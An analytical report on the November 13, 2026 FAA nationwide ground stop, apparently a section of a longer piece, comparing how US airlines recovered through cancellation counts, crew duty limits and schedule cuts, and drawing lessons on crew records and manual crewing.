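On Friday, November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted almost all departures in the United States. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. The fault was in the air traffic network. Shepardson's *After days of flight disruptions, officials see system back to normal* (2026) reports that a contractor replaced a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and that a recently replaced router in Amarillo, Texas, then began flooding other routers with data. EconoTimes' *United Resolves Outage Delaying Departures as U.S. Carriers Rebuild Schedules* (2026) reports that 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centers became unstable. Airline crew software had no part in causing the stop, so the following days are a fairly clean test of how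 well airlines recover.

Lin, using counts from the tracking service FlightAware, reports 9,201 cancellations on Friday, 6,698 on Saturday and at least 1,956 by Sunday evening, about 17,850 in total. Nearly half came on Saturday and Sunday, after the airspace had reopened. ABC News' *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives an average cancellation rate of 3.4% before that Friday. At that rate, about 2,500 of the roughly 74,500 US departures scheduled over the three days would have been cancelled anyway, a seventh of all the cancellations.

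The FAA's count for Friday is higher, at 12,462, but the agency warned that it could not tie all of them to the stop. Major airlines accounted for 9,082 of those, close to FlightAware's figure and to the 9,266 flights that the analytics company Cirium listed as cancelled or departing at least three hours late (Airways' *U.S. Flight Disruption Continues After FAA Lifts Ground Stop*). So the counts probably differ mainly on smaller operators.

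A stop of under five hours can disrupt the next day's flights because crews run out of legal working hours. Suppose a crew reports at noon and is due to finish at 9 p.m. A delay of four and three-quarter hours pushes the finish to 1:45 a.m., almost 14 hours after the crew reported. If the limit is 13 hours, the crew can't fly the last flight. If the limit is 14, it can, but if it then needs ten hours of rest, it isn't available until 11:45 a.m. and misses any morning flight. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said Friday night's departures would depend on finding pilots and flight attendants, and that some aircraft would have to wait until Saturday.

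Aircraft were in the wrong places too. Andrew Charlton, a consultant, said in KSL's *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* that an aircraft goes on to a third and a fourth city rather than just flying out and back. Rebooking passengers took longest. If airlines carry three million people a day with 85% of seats full, they have about 530,000 empty seats a day. Seating a million stranded passengers would take two days even if every flight ran.

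Most of the cancellations came late, as the counts from the night before show.

| | Cancelled by the night before | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, November 14 | 1,201 | 6,698 |
| Sunday, November 15 | Over 875 | About 2,100 |
| Monday, November 16 | 88 | About 770 |

The first Saturday figure is Cirium's and covers only departures from US airports, so the two Saturday counts are not strictly comparable. The later Monday count comes from *DFW Airport Still Reeling from FAA Ground Stop* (2026), by the local outlet Focal News, which cites FlightAware. Still, on all three days airlines cancelled more flights overnight or on the day itself than they had by the previous evening. As a group, they kept flying rather than resetting as Southwest had in 2022. They cancelled the flights they could not crew or equip and were mostly back to normal by Monday. That approach had failed at Southwest,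 but the November 2026 disruption ended at a known moment and, unlike the 2022 storm, did not keep causing new cancellations for days.

### How the airlines compared

Shepardson gives the share of flights that five airlines cancelled, apparently for Sunday. *FAA Ground Stop* (Cartwright, 2026) lists the dates for which each airline let passengers change their trips for free, which roughly indicate how long it expected trouble to last.

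| | Free changes for travel on | Cancelled, apparently on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | November 13–15 | About 28% |
| American | November 13–18 | 20% |
| Delta | November 13–15 | 3% to 5% |
| United | November 13–15 | 3% to 5% |
| Southwest | November 13–16 | 3% to 5% |

American was still having the most trouble on Monday, with 165 cancellations and nearly 880 delays by 2 p.m., according to Focal News. United had a separate fault in its own systems that day, so its Monday delays are a poor measure of its recovery from the stop.

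Southwest's result is the best sign so far that it has improved at recovery. It was the airline that could not restart in 2022, but in 2026, after a stop that hit every airline at once, it was among the three that were nearly back to normal within two days. It did this with a network that still runs mostly from city to city, which supports Jordan and Murray's view that the network was not the main problem in 2022.

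The figures aren't enough to rank the airlines, though. A fair comparison would need each airline's cancellations for every day and the number of crews out of place on Friday night. The stop also ended at 8:15 p.m. in New York but at 5:15 p.m. in California, so an airline with more of its flights in the West had more of its day left to recover than JetBlue, whose main bases are in the East. The figures also don't link a fast recovery to a particular program, because GE's three customers are unnamed.

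JetBlue's experience is a warning about early cuts. Flight Delays Today's *Is the Ground Stop Over?* (2026), citing CNN, reports that on Friday night JetBlue cancelled all its remaining flights except those to Europe from New York's JFK airport and Boston. Of the five airlines, it made the most decisive cut but had the highest cancellation rate on Sunday. It may have been hit hardest, but ending the day early also leaves aircraft and crews wherever they happen to be. Southwest's cut in 2022 lasted three days and included flights to move people and aircraft back into position.

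### What recovery needs

The need for accurate records of crew locations has the most evidence. Southwest and Delta both had working programs that could not help because these records were wrong. Small error rates matter because a flight needs its whole crew. If a flight has six crew members and each one's record has an independent 98% chance of being right, about 11% of flights will be missing somebody. At 95%, the share is 26%. Delta's method of prompting crew members to enter their own location when they logged on is cheap, and it avoids the telephone queue that blocked Southwest. It works best if crews use it every day, so that nobody has to learn it during a storm.

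An airline also needs a way to shrink its schedule before it loses track of people. The main evidence is Southwest's recovery after December 26, and IndiGo's in 2025 also depended partly on flying less. In November 2025, most of the controllers due to work one Saturday in Atlanta called off. The Points Guy reports that Delta then cancelled hundreds more flights than it had planned to, in order to recover. Planners could prepare such cuts in advance. For instance, they could draw up a winter schedule with a third fewer flights, in which every crew ends the day at its base or a booked hotel. That would answer most of the union's objection to the axe.

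Spare crews stop one late cancellation from causing the next, but only if they are in the right place and the airline can use them. IndiGo had too few captains for its schedule, while Southwest had plenty of pilots but many were deadheading, or riding as passengers. The easiest improvement at Southwest would have been a quick, legal way to let a deadheading pilot take over the flight they were already on.

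Airlines need to practice crewing flights by hand, mainly so that managers know how few flights their staff can handle that way. By one account, Comair's staff saved seven flights using a paper method during a four-hour power cut. At that pace, they could have crewed about 42 flights a day, under 4% of the schedule. An airline that had measured its own pace would know how far to cut its schedule when its software failed. Murray asked Congress to press Southwest for full-scale simulations and exercises that include front-line staff.

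There is less direct evidence for giving someone clear authority to stop using a tool. Southwest's crew schedulers told dispatchers over the weekend that they could take no more inquiries, but the airline didn't make its large schedule cut until Monday. Whether anyone in crew scheduling had the power to order it sooner is unclear. A rule agreed in advance would help. In the example of the 200 stale assignments, the backlog grew whenever fewer than half were still valid by the time crews received them. If the share fell below half, a duty manager could have standing permission to stop sending out the solver's plans, cut the schedule and correct the records first.

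The FAA did roughly this on November 13. Its officials could not quickly find what was overloading the network, so they stopped departures. By Sunday they had disabled the routers where the trouble began and the same function on about 60 similar ones, although they still did not know the root cause.
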